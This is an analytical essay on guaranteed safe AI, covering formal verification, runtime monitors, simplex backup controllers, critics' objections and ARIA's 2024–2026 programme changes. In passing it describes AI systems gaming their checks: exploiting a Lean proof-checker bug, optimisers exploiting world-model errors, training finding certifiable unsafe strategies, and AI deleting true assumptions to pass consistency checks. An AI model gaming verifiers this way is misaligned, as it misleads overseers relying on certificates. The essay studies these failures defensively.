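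Researchers can respond by extending the proof to cover more of the software's surroundings. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a method that includes a formal model of the Linux operating system and the processor. The proof shows that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally however the modelled operating system responds. If the model allows a request to arrive in several pieces, the proof would rule out crashes like the one in Verdi. But it covers only the ways a particular test program uses the software, and engineers still have to make sure that real versions of Linux and real processors behave as the model describes.

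The proof checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a short, bogus proof of the theorem, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. A mathematician would be unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, and would be suspicious of a tiny proof of a famous theorem. But an AI rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to look for such bugs, and the gatekeeper design relies on the checker to catch an AI's invalid proofs.

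### Bridge rules and saboteurs

The bridge-design debate on LessWrong was about this difference between accidents and deliberate search. The sceptic warned that a saboteur could follow every design rule and still produce a bridge that collapses. Every set of rules permits some bad designs. An honest engineer would seldom produce one, because it would look odd and serve no purpose, but a saboteur would search for one. The sceptic also doubted that today's rules are precise enough for anyone to prove that a design follows them.

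Omohundro's answer was to change what the proof covers. Instead of proving that a design follows the usual rules, engineers would prove that

for every action a that an attacker in class A can take, the system stays safe

Omohundro suggested they use branch and bound, a method that divides the possible actions into regions and rules out whole regions at once instead of checking each action. Suppose the threat to a bridge is a ship hitting one of its piers, and that heavier and faster ships always do more damage. If the pier can survive a 50,000-tonne ship at 5 knots, it can survive every lighter and slower one, so engineers can set aside that region and divide up the rest.

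HACMS shows that this can work for software. It clearly defined its class of attackers, who knew everything about the system and could send it any message, but had no physical access to it. Later they could also run any program in the Linux compartment. Engineers would have to stop attackers with physical access by other means, such as tamper protection.

The physical world makes the class harder to define. Omohundro brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024, killing six people, after a container ship lost power and hit a pier. A commenter asked what anyone could have proved about the ship. It wasn't obvious how detailed the model should be. Modelling the ship's power supply from basic physics would be impossible, while a proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial because the diagram assumes that the supply never fails.

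The same commenter pointed out that a safe design does not guarantee a safe ship. Managers might remove safety features to save money, shipbuilders might cut corners, and crews might ignore the manual, on any of about 60,000 ships. Omohundro conceded that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but he thought engineers could still limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do. He hoped that robots and detailed digital records would eventually make it possible to check every step after the design.

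Limiting the damage is the more practical part of this reply. Engineers who protect the piers against any ship up to a certain weight and speed do not have to prove anything about the ships' generators or crews, because they can assume that a ship may lose power at the worst possible moment. They still have to choose the right limits, and a bridge from 1977 may have to withstand ships much larger than its designers imagined.

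### Rowhammer

Even a complete list of an attacker's possible actions is not enough if the model is wrong about what those actions do. Omohundro gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Programmers treat each memory cell as a box that keeps its contents until a program changes them. This is normally accurate, but the cells are electrical components packed so closely that when software repeatedly accesses some of them, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in their neighbours. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys.

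Rowhammer can let a program change data that it has no permission to write to. The seL4 theorem about access rules excludes this only if memory behaves as the hardware model specifies. A successful attack would not reveal a mistake in the proof, but it would mean that the real machine can do something the model does not allow, so the model is not a sound overapproximation. HACMS excluded such faults by assuming that the hardware was correct.

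Non-malicious programs have no reason to access memory in this way, so ordinary use gives little warning of the problem. Omohundro says that the weakness has worsened as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly, and that defenders have been losing a "cat and mouse game" with attackers. He proposed to model the electrical effect, work out which access patterns cause it, and use AI to rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns.

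This would extend the model to a lower layer, much as CompCert's developers extended their proof to the front end. But an attacker would not agree to have a malicious program rewritten, so the computer would also have to refuse any program without the new proof. And engineers could model the effect only after somebody had discovered it, just as nobody at Thule could have added the moon to the radar model before thinking of it.

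### Why a stronger optimiser makes the same error more dangerous

Omohundro accepted that testing works well when nobody is trying to cause a failure. If future inputs resemble the test inputs, test results give an upper limit on the probability of error. If a program passes a million random tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. That may be excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker who can try 100 million inputs might still find 300 that make it fail. A proof that no input causes a failure would leave the attacker with nothing to find, as long as the model is right.

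If the model is wrong, a longer search helps the attacker. Suppose that one design in a million passes the model's safety check but would fail in reality. An honest engineer who picks a single approved design has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a bad one. A saboteur who understands reality better than the model does can examine N approved designs and choose the worst. If each is a random pick, the chance of finding at least one bad design is

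1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

This probability is 0.1% for a thousand designs, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million, although the model contains the same error in each case. A clever saboteur could succeed with far fewer attempts, because they would not pick designs at random.

The risk from a flawed model therefore depends on who or what chooses the actions. In the earlier formula for the chance of harm, (1 − δ)ε + δ, engineers cannot treat δ as a fixed property of the model. If they estimate δ by watching a cautious controller, their figure may be much too low for a more capable one.

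A controller can cause harm through an error in the model without being malicious. Suppose an undersea cable can carry 500 megawatts, but the grid model gives its capacity as 550. A controller that never imports more than 400 megawatts through the cable will never overload it. A better optimiser, instructed to minimise the cost of electricity, will import 550 whenever power is cheap at the other end. If that happens on 100 evenings a year, it will overload the cable 100 times, each time with a valid certificate. Replacing the first controller with the second would make the grid more dangerous without any change to the model, the specification or the proof checker.

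Training can add to this pressure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers an AI system that learns from the verdicts of a flawed "helper", such as another model that scores its answers. The system is more likely to exploit the helper's flaws if its training rewards it for good verdicts, and if it has more computing power to find those flaws. The risk is lower if the helper checks for something largely unrelated to what the system is learning to achieve.

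In the 2024 gatekeeper workflow, a failed check sends the controller back for more training until a certificate passes. This selects for controllers that are safe according to the model. Most of them may be safe in reality too, but if a mistake in the model makes some dangerous strategy easy to certify, training can find that strategy without anyone intending it. Engineers could reduce the risk by building a second model separately and using it only for a final check. They would have to avoid retraining the controller every time it failed that check, because the second model would then become part of training too.

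## Checking the match after deployment

A second model can catch some errors before a controller is deployed, but others will show up only in operation. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore also relies on the runtime monitor, which switches control to a backup if incoming data don't match the model's predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that switching an AI off can be dangerous, for example if it is driving a car, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state.

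This makes the engineers' task easier in one way, because they can tolerate some mismatches between the model and the world as long as they notice them in time and the backup still works when the model is wrong.

### The black-box simplex architecture

A common design for handing over control is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A decision module switches from an advanced controller, often a neural network, to a simpler baseline controller while the baseline can still keep the system safe. In the original version, engineers have to verify the baseline controller.

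Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, developed the variant that Ammann described, in which nobody has to verify either controller. It repeats four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller extends this into a plan that begins with the proposed command and then retreats to safety.
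3. The decision module runs the plan through a model of the system. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe forever afterwards.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores it and the system carries out the first command. If the module rejects the plan or runs out of time, the system carries out the next command from the last plan it accepted.

Suppose a car's advanced controller proposes a lane change. The full plan might be to change lanes, pull over and stop. If the next proposal would leave no room to stop, the decision module rejects it and the car continues with the old plan, which still ends with a stop at the roadside. A car that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one. Mehmood and colleagues proved this for any pair of controllers, however bad, provided that the decision module and its model are correct.

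Ammann's point about checking only a couple of steps ahead applies to the advanced controller, but the stored plan has to be safe forever. Mehmood and colleagues made this practical to check by choosing plans with simple endings. In one simulation, robots followed a plan for about ten steps and then coasted in straight lines, so the module only had to check that those lines never crossed.

They also simulated 15 F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. When the aircraft relied on neural networks adapted from an existing collision-avoidance system, two collided. When the same networks served as the baseline controller in a black-box simplex architecture, the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the required 1,500. The architecture can therefore make unreliable controllers safe, but the experiment had no model–world gap, because the decision module predicted the flights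 with the same aircraft model that the simulation used. A real aircraft that turned slightly more widely than the model predicted could have come within 1,500 feet of another.

### Guarantees that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested that each verification of an AI cover only a limited period. If nobody has verified the AI for the next period before the current one ends, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time to prepare the next certificate.

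Frequent verification is most useful if it starts from fresh measurements. Suppose uncertainty about some quantity grows by 10% a minute. An uncertainty of 1 unit becomes about 117 units after 50 minutes, but only 1.6 after 5. Engineers who measure again every 5 minutes can therefore prove much more about the next 5 minutes than if they relied on the first measurement. Even if guarantees hold only for short periods, which is the most Dickson expected, a series of them can cover a long operation.

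However, verifying again with the same model does not correct the model's errors. If something outside the model has a 1% chance of happening each day, there is a 26% chance that it will happen within 30 days, whether the engineers issue one certificate for the month or a new one every morning. They reduce the risk only if they use what they learn to improve the model.

Shutting down when a certificate runs out also has to be safe. An electricity grid cannot just stop, because that would cause a blackout, so human operators or conventional software would have to be ready to take over each time.

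### What a monitor can detect

Some mismatches are easy to detect. If the model rules something out completely, one reliable observation of it is enough to reveal a mismatch. In the heated tank, for instance, a thermometer could reveal an excessive disturbance within a minute, about ten minutes before the tank could overheat.

Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors for models that allow a set of probability distributions, as GS AI world models do. Each monitor works like a gambler who bets against the model, starting with 1 unit of money and placing only bets that would not make a profit on average under any distribution in the set. If the model is right, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. A monitor that raises the alarm at that point therefore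 has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs.

In their example, a robot moves left or right along a line. According to the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind makes 95% of moves to the right succeed but only 55% of moves to the left. One permitted bet on a move to the right multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. If the model were right, the average multiplier would be at most

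0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

In the wind, the money typically grows by a factor of

1.1^0.95 × 0.4^0.05 ≈ 1.046

per move to the right. At that rate, reaching 100 units takes about 100 such moves, and even the best fixed bet would need about 90. That may be soon enough for a robot in a warehouse, but not for one near the edge of a cliff.

A monitor that only watches for the harm itself can take far too long to detect a problem. Suppose a certificate states that the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000 per month, but the true chance is 1 in 100. On average, the first blackout would still take more than eight years to happen. For an earlier warning, engineers have to monitor the assumptions behind the certified limit, such as how often transformers fail.

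They also have to choose what information the monitor uses. If the robot moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed in the wind, as the model predicts. Only a monitor that takes direction into account can detect the error. Kurečka and colleagues showed that an earlier type of monitor, which combines its evidence into a single score, can fail to detect some systematic errors. They tested their own design in 925 cases across 23 environments. It detected mismatches faster than existing monitors and missed far fewer when it used additional information about the situation.

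The 1% limit applies only to false alarms, and there is no similar limit on missed mismatches. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which monitors whether a type of proof certificate still holds, likewise guarantees a low false-alarm rate but measures accuracy only by experiment. Researchers can calculate how often a monitor gives false alarms from what the model allows, but to calculate how often it misses a mismatch, they would need to know all the ways in which the world might differ from the model.

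A monitor can use only the data that engineers collect. If they measure the temperature of the undersea cable whose capacity the model overstates, they may find it hotter than the model predicts and reduce the flow before the cable fails. If they measure only the flow, a reading above the true capacity will look normal, and they may not notice the problem until the cable breaks.

### Whether an alarm comes in time

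Even a correct alarm helps only if

time to detect + time to switch + time to recover < time until harm

A sudden failure may leave no time at all. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) investigated this with simulated robots that handle objects. They saved each robot's state every few steps, then ran 128,340 continuations from the saved states to see whether the robot could have recovered.

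In one set of tests, a robot failed 66 of 481 tasks. For 32 of the failures, the researchers found no saved state from which the robot had, by their cautious estimate, at least an even chance of completing the task, whether it carried on or tried a scripted recovery. Even a perfect alarm would probably not have prevented these failures.

False alarms wasted time too. The researchers considered a monitor that stops the robot and makes it start again. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it also interrupted more than about 2% to 3% of successful attempts. A simple monitor designed to interrupt 5% of them was worse than no monitor. But these failures only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, it would be worth accepting many more false alarms.

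In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous failure in a driving simulator. They made a neural network miss a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, and the car crashed in all 10 runs. They then added a safety layer that detects obstacles with lidar (laser distance measurements) and simple geometry, and brakes if the network has missed one. With this layer, the car did not crash in any of 10 runs.

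The safety layer also stopped the car when it didn't need to. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car completed its route in only 1 run out of 10. Bansal and colleagues improved this to 7 out of 10 by letting the safety layer use the network's estimate of where the lanes were. But this change makes a crash more likely if the network misjudges the lanes and misses an obstacle at the same time.

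### What the fallback requires

These results depend on working sensors and brakes, and on obstacles that stay still. The network and the safety layer both use lidar, so a lidar fault could affect the main controller and its backup together. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with digital control systems. According to *GURU* (2026), the cause of simultaneous failure they worry about most is a software fault in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that engineers have to examine everything the two controllers share, including power supplies, processors and memory.

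The backup also needs a safe state that it can reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so Mehmood and colleagues suggested that aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross, giving people time to intervene. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the advanced controller can operate only where the backup provably recovers. They enlarge this region by switching between several backup controllers.

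A more basic difficulty is that an alarm may mean the world model is wrong, and the proof that the backup is safe may depend on that same model. Suppose a wet road doubles a car's stopping distance, but the decision module's model assumes the road is dry. The car could then collide with something while following its stored plan for a safe stop.

Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car includes a partial solution, a backup with a more limited safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. There can be several levels of backup. On the electricity grid, a backup that imports nothing through the undersea cable will never overload it, whatever the cable's capacity. But the backup would still depend on the assumption that other power stations can meet demand.

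### Hatfield-Dodds's objection to monitoring a guaranteed system

Hatfield-Dodds thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea. But in a comment on Ammann's reply, he said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", since there would be no reason to watch for failures in a system already proved safe.

The answer is that the guarantee is conditional. It limits the chance of harm *if* the world behaves as the model allows, so engineers have good reason to check whether it does. The earlier formula for the chance of harm can include the monitor's contribution. Let c be the share of mismatches that the monitor catches and the backup handles in time. In the worst case, where every other mismatch ends in harm,

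chance of harm ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ(1 − c)

If the chance of a mismatch (δ) is 1 in 100 and a monitor deals with 90% of mismatches, the second term falls from 1% to 0.1%. The proof helps with monitoring by giving engineers a list of assumptions to check.

This answers the charge that monitoring is pointless, but c is hard to estimate. Engineers can introduce faults deliberately and count how many the monitor catches. They can't do this for faults they haven't imagined, and they are less likely to have installed the right sensors to detect them.

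Hatfield-Dodds's objection also gives some reason to doubt the word "guaranteed". A commenter who works on GS AI compared the approach to layers of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but the others may cover them. The commenter wrote that if people agreed with that description, the name "guaranteed safe AI" would be a misnomer.

### Dickson's Limitation 5

Monitoring may also fail to reveal that somebody has installed the wrong machine. A DNA synthesiser with a hidden backdoor could behave exactly as the model predicts until someone used the backdoor. Dickson asked in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* how anyone could know that the machine in a proof "is *this* machine – i.e. the one sitting in front of us". The wiring might differ, or a part might have a manufacturing defect.

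To find out, inspectors might need the full design and permission to take the machine apart, which would create new security risks. Dickson thought the problem was even worse for a chatbot on the internet, because users cannot see the computer running it. According to his Limitation 5, any guarantee about a physical system will need "intensive, continuous physical inspections". Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, had hoped for certificates that people could check with minimal trust in one another.

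Ammann replied that cryptographic authentication can show that a certificate belongs to a specified system and that nobody has changed it. For software, the certificate could include a fingerprint of the verified program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A secure chip would calculate the fingerprint of the program it is running and sign the result with a secret key. A user anywhere could then check that the fingerprints match.

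Ammann suggested that flexHEG could support this. The name is short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposal to build such checks into AI hardware. She acknowledged that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for tamper-detecting devices that erase their own keys is meant to help with that. Each measure leaves something for inspectors to do:

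| Measure | What it can establish | What still needs physical inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic authentication of the certificate | The certificate is genuine and refers to a particular design or program | Whether the machine matches the design |
| Secure hardware such as flexHEG | Which program the chip is running | Whether the chip is sound, and what it controls |
| Tamper-evident hardware | Whether anyone has opened or altered the device since its makers sealed it | What was inside at the time, and whether the tamper detection works |

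For example, a chip in a DNA synthesiser could correctly report that it was running the verified program while somebody used a second computer to operate the valves. A tamper-evident case around the whole machine might prevent this, but only if it detected every kind of break-in. Omohundro acknowledged in a comment on Ammann's post that proofs of security against physical attacks would go beyond today's common practice.

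Dickson is therefore right that physical inspection remains necessary, but it may not need to be continuous. Inspectors could examine a machine thoroughly at the factory and then rely on tamper detection and occasional checks. His chatbot example is too pessimistic, since a remote user can check which program is running if they trust the chip and its manufacturer. The user would still need a proof that the program is safe, and Ammann does not expect such proofs for chatbots.

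Ammann also suggested protecting companies' secrets with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could then prove that its software had some property without publishing the code. This would reduce Dickson's worry about giving inspectors access to confidential designs, but the proof would not show whether a valve was connected to the right computer.

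In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open challenges. She writes that a regulator who receives a safety case from a company needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question "and not some other system". She names zero-knowledge proofs, supply-chain security and confidential computing (which protects data while a computer processes it) as relevant fields, but says that adapting their methods to this problem "requires further work".

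## How the programme's plans changed from 2024 to 2026

Between Dalrymple's first thesis in February 2024 and Ammann's in May 2026, ARIA cancelled one of the programme's three technical areas, chose cybersecurity as the new first application and gave up one of the programme's main political aims. Software is much easier to model than most of the physical world, so the switch to cybersecurity affects how far the critics' arguments still apply.

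### The revisions of 2024

Dalrymple made the first changes within months, after asking for public comments. Some of the feedback concerned whether anyone could apply the research. In version 1.1 of the thesis, he therefore moved the first call for application teams from last place to second, after the call for theorists. He wanted these teams to tell the others early what their industries needed.

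He also accepted a weaker kind of guarantee, adding estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" to the sound bounds that the machine-learning area had been looking for. Suppose a specification allows a blackout risk of at most 1 in 1,000 per month. A sound upper bound of 0.9 in 1,000 proves that the modelled risk is within the limit. An asymptotically correct method might give 0.9 in 1,000 after a day of computing and 1.3 in 1,000 after a week. Its users know that the estimate will eventually converge on the correct value, but not how wrong it is now.

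Dalrymple required such estimates to include adversarial training, in which an AI searches for the worst case among the Knightian unknowns. If the search misses the worst case, the estimate will be too low.

An untrusted AI could still supply evidence for an estimate of this kind. It would record every step of its calculation, and a checker would confirm that the steps were valid and that the random numbers came from a public source nobody can control. Without the check on the random numbers, the AI could run a simulation many times and submit the most favourable result.

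These changes weaken the guarantee even if the model matches the world. In the formula (1 − δ)ε + δ, even ε may now be an estimate of unknown accuracy.

Version 1.2, from August 2024, still centred on the gatekeeper, which Dalrymple hoped would also change international politics. He used a simple game-theoretic model in which the main players in AI decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Their choice depends on how many years they expect the research to take and what share of unrestricted AI's profit they expect to earn in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that they then expected 30 years and 3%, which made cooperation look undesirable to everyone. A successful programme might lead them to expect 13 years and 6% instead, and in the model each player would then be willing to cooperate as long as the others did.

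### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area

Applications for ARIA's £18 million machine-learning grant were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before then, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple explained the change in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit evaluator, showed the same trend. He had planned to pay a team to develop the skills that the gatekeeper workflow needed. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of them soon anyway, so ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools.

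The cancelled area's first objective was to train AI to help experts build world models, the work closest to the critics' main complaint. Dalrymple's decision makes sense if general-purpose AI becomes good at this work without special training. But the METR results he cited measured AI's performance on software tasks, and programming skill may not carry over to describing a power grid or a hospital. HASH, a start-up that works on the programme, wrote in May 2026 that the new thesis had "stepped back" from this research. HASH still considered the question important and continued to invest in it.

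In the same interview, Dalrymple said the tools should go beyond controlling physical systems and also help people verify software and hardware, and audit groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect those connections. He preferred projects like this because they give results quickly, and he expected AI to transform society sooner than he had once thought.

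He also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their models. He thought a proof checker would be much harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, although an AI could still earn its reward by exploiting a loose specification.

### From physical systems to cybersecurity

In early 2026, Ammann took over as director and ARIA dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems, though projects from the first round could run to completion. ARIA explained on its programme page that it had originally aimed to show the world a much less risky way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. This aim relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA wrote had since been falsified by rapid progress.

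A gatekeeper restrains an AI only if people have to go through the gatekeeper to use the AI. Once anyone can download a dangerous model and run it without a gatekeeper, it makes more sense to protect the things the model might attack. This reason is unrelated to the accuracy of world models.

Ammann said she changed the thesis's direction in version 2.0 because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. She replaced the goal of agreement with "societal resilience", meaning that important systems should withstand attacks and accidents. She still hoped that successful demonstrations would change what researchers, engineers and regulators believed was possible.

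Neither Dalrymple in the interview nor Ammann in the thesis mentioned Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds or their arguments. The reasons Dalrymple and Ammann gave are therefore not evidence that the change was a concession to the critics.

Ammann also renumbered the technical areas. With Machine Learning gone, Applications moved from TA3 to TA2, and TA1 became "Tooling". The substantive differences between the two versions are as follows.

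| | Version 1.1 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | An AI controller keeps the risk of harm in its surroundings below a ceiling | At first, security software meets its specification; later, control systems and decision tools do too |
| Who builds the models | Experts, with AI fine-tuned for the purpose | Experts, with general-purpose AI agents |
| What humans audit | World models and specifications | Specifications and assumptions, with tools that point out the decisions people need to make |
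| Kind of guarantee | Limits on probability, either sound or asymptotically correct | Machine-checked proofs for software, quantitative guarantees for control systems, and consistency for some scientific models |

### The argument for starting with software

On 20 May 2026, ARIA invited proposals for £20 million of cybersecurity projects, arguing that AI was making attacks much easier. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but they have to fix every flaw that matters, while an attacker needs only one. ARIA wanted proofs that rule out whole classes of flaws at once.

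Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 microkernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA expected AI to change this, citing a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf models wrote provably correct programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so the results don't measure how well AI can write them.

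ARIA's argument that the plan was feasible concerned "pure cyber", its term for attacks that people carry out by sending bits through wires. It described the possible entry points for such an attack as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". An attacker can only send inputs, and programmers decide what the software does with each one. Engineers have no comparable description of the weather or the human body to start from, because nobody designed them.

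This is a good reason to expect a smaller model–world gap, but ARIA excluded phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels. It estimated that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave 60% to 70% of that cost.

The qualification "in principle" also matters. Rowhammer attacks seem to count as pure cyber, because the attacker only has to run software. ARIA hopes to extend proofs from the program down to the chip's logic design. That would remove many errors in between, but ordinary logic designs leave out the electrical interference that Rowhammer exploits.

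ARIA acknowledged most of this. It wrote that "the specification itself may be incomplete", that the threat model may leave out real attacks, and that the trusted parts of a system may rest on assumptions that fail in use. In a letter encouraging people to apply, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) added that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Critics had made the same points, but Dalrymple and his co-authors had also made them in 2024, so the wording does not show who influenced whom.

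ARIA's remedy was to pay people to attack the results. Between three and six "Blue Teams" will receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified software. A separate Red Team, with full access to their work, will try to break it. The projects run in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, the Blue Teams build and verify a component against a stated specification and threat model.
2. For one week, the Red Team attacks it and reports every attempt.
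3. For one week, the Blue Teams study the report and choose the next target.

The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and must finish by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles. One Red Team has to attack up to six systems in the same week, whereas the HACMS attackers had six weeks at a time. A week without a successful attack will therefore be weaker evidence that a system is secure than the HACMS results were, even though the attackers will have AI.

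Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gave 31 October 2026 as a further deadline for Blue Teams. ARIA has since moved the programme into a group called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". It promised on its updated page to announce the first successful applicants "in the coming months".

### Consistency instead of correctness

Ammann proposed a different standard for climate science, epidemiology, ecology and economics. She wrote that evidence in these fields comes in many forms and people are unsure what causes what, so modellers may have to change what they verify "from correctness to consistency". Her aim was to make the models easier to audit, combine and use in important decisions, not to certify an AI that acts on them.

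Ammann did not define consistency. In logic, a set of assumptions is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. One part of an epidemic model might assume that people are infectious for 4 days, while the part that predicts hospital admissions assumes 8. Software could find this contradiction even if different teams had written the two parts years apart. This would be useful because scientists often build large models from other people's components.

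But a consistent model can still be wrong, even if it also fits the data. Let R be the average number of people whom each infected person infects at the start of an epidemic, and d the number of days for which they are infectious. In a standard model, cases at first grow at a daily rate of

(R − 1)/d

and the epidemic starts to shrink once the immune share of the population passes

1 − 1/R

The growth rate is 0.25 whether R is 2 and d is 4, or R is 3 and d is 8. Both versions are consistent and predict the same early case numbers, but the epidemic starts to shrink when 50% of people are immune in the first version and 67% in the second. A health service that chose the wrong version could vaccinate too few people.

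Modellers can avoid choosing if their language allows for Knightian uncertainty. They could state only that d is between 4 and 8 and that cases grow at 0.25 per day. Then R is between 2 and 3, and immunity in 67% of the population is enough in every case. This result is more honest, but it still relies on evidence that d lies in that range and on the structure of the model, which assumes, for example, that people who recover stay immune. A consistency check cannot confirm either the range or the structure.

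The check could even make a model worse. The easiest way to remove a contradiction is to delete one of the assumptions that cause it, and that assumption may be the true one. If researchers rewarded an AI only for making a model consistent, it could learn to delete true assumptions, since a model with no assumptions at all is consistent.

Dalrymple's 2024 list of areas for a possible gatekeeper demonstration included epidemics and the weather. Ammann's goals in these fields are more modest and more realistic. But this means a successful consistency proof in epidemiology would not refute the critics, who never denied that people can prove things about models.

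### Which criticisms the new plan meets

The critics' arguments apply very differently to security software and to the physical systems that Ammann wants to reach later.

| Criticism | Security software | Energy, transport and medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| A proof covers a model, not the world (Dickson's Limitation 1) | Mostly avoided, because people design what the software does | Open |
| The worst threats are too hard to model (Limitation 2) | Avoided for hacking; open for biology and persuasion | Open where people's bodies or choices matter |
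| Data about the starting state will be missing (Limitation 3) | Mostly avoided, because engineers can set or check the starting state | Partly answered by models that allow a range of starting states |
| AI will not help enough with modelling and specification (Limitation 4) | Partly answered | Open |
| Someone has to inspect the physical machine (Limitation 5) | Open | Open |
| The specification may be wrong (Hatfield-Dodds) | Partly answered by the Red Team | Open |

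For example, a firewall for a power station can be verified without a model of electricity demand, because the firewall only has to let the right messages through and block the rest. Verifying a controller for the same power station would require a model of demand, the weather, the condition of the cables and everything else that can cause a blackout.

The Red Team will probably find some errors in specifications, particularly those that let an attacker in. It is less likely to find errors that harm the owner without helping an attacker. Suppose the specification requires the firewall to block messages in an unfamiliar format, but engineers sometimes use an old format in emergencies that the firewall doesn't recognise. The firewall could withstand every attack and still block an urgent instruction. ARIA plans to guard against this by asking people who run critical infrastructure to help with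 the specifications.

The new plan also partly addresses Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that supporters use one kind of problem to argue that the approach is feasible and another to argue that it is important, because AI-assisted hacking is an important problem and proofs have worked for software. However, in the discussion under Ammann's reply to critics, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that better software security "would be great" but was "not really an AI safety agenda". He later clarified that it could be part of one.

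Another participant disagreed with him, pointing out that AI companies could not yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. If someone stole a powerful AI from a careful company, the company's other precautions might achieve little. ARIA's 2026 call fits this argument, since its targets include the software that runs AI models. But secure software would not stop someone from misusing an AI they had obtained legally, or stop an AI from manipulating its users.

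Ammann still plans to apply the tools to physical systems as they improve, in energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains, industrial processes and medical devices. Some of these systems would keep much of the gatekeeper design, with a main controller, a runtime monitor, a backup controller and a certificate for the combination. Her list of possible applications also includes robots working near people and medical triage.

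The programme may have little time for this because it ends in late 2027. Ammann left open whether to invite another round of applications that year. Any team that joined then would have only months to build a model of a physical system and collect evidence that the model was right.

### The vaporware charge and the lock wager

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and ended with the Royal Society's motto, "Nullius in verba" (roughly, "take nobody's word for it"). The commenter who thought the charge unfair replied that researchers in the field had not promised major projects for 2024, and that several had chosen to work on concepts first and wait for AI to get better at formal mathematics.

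That defence was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that AI has become far better at formal mathematics. New demonstrations have appeared, but the best ones concern software. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark described work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. Such a project can show that proofs are becoming easier to produce, which Hatfield-Dodds never disputed. His doubts were about useful, sound models of the kinds of situations in which people fear AI.

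His wager on a mechanical lock would test those doubts more directly. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed the lock in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* as one of 14 projects. Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. A co-author of the GS AI paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

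- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a design with a formal proof that it cannot be picked mechanically, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
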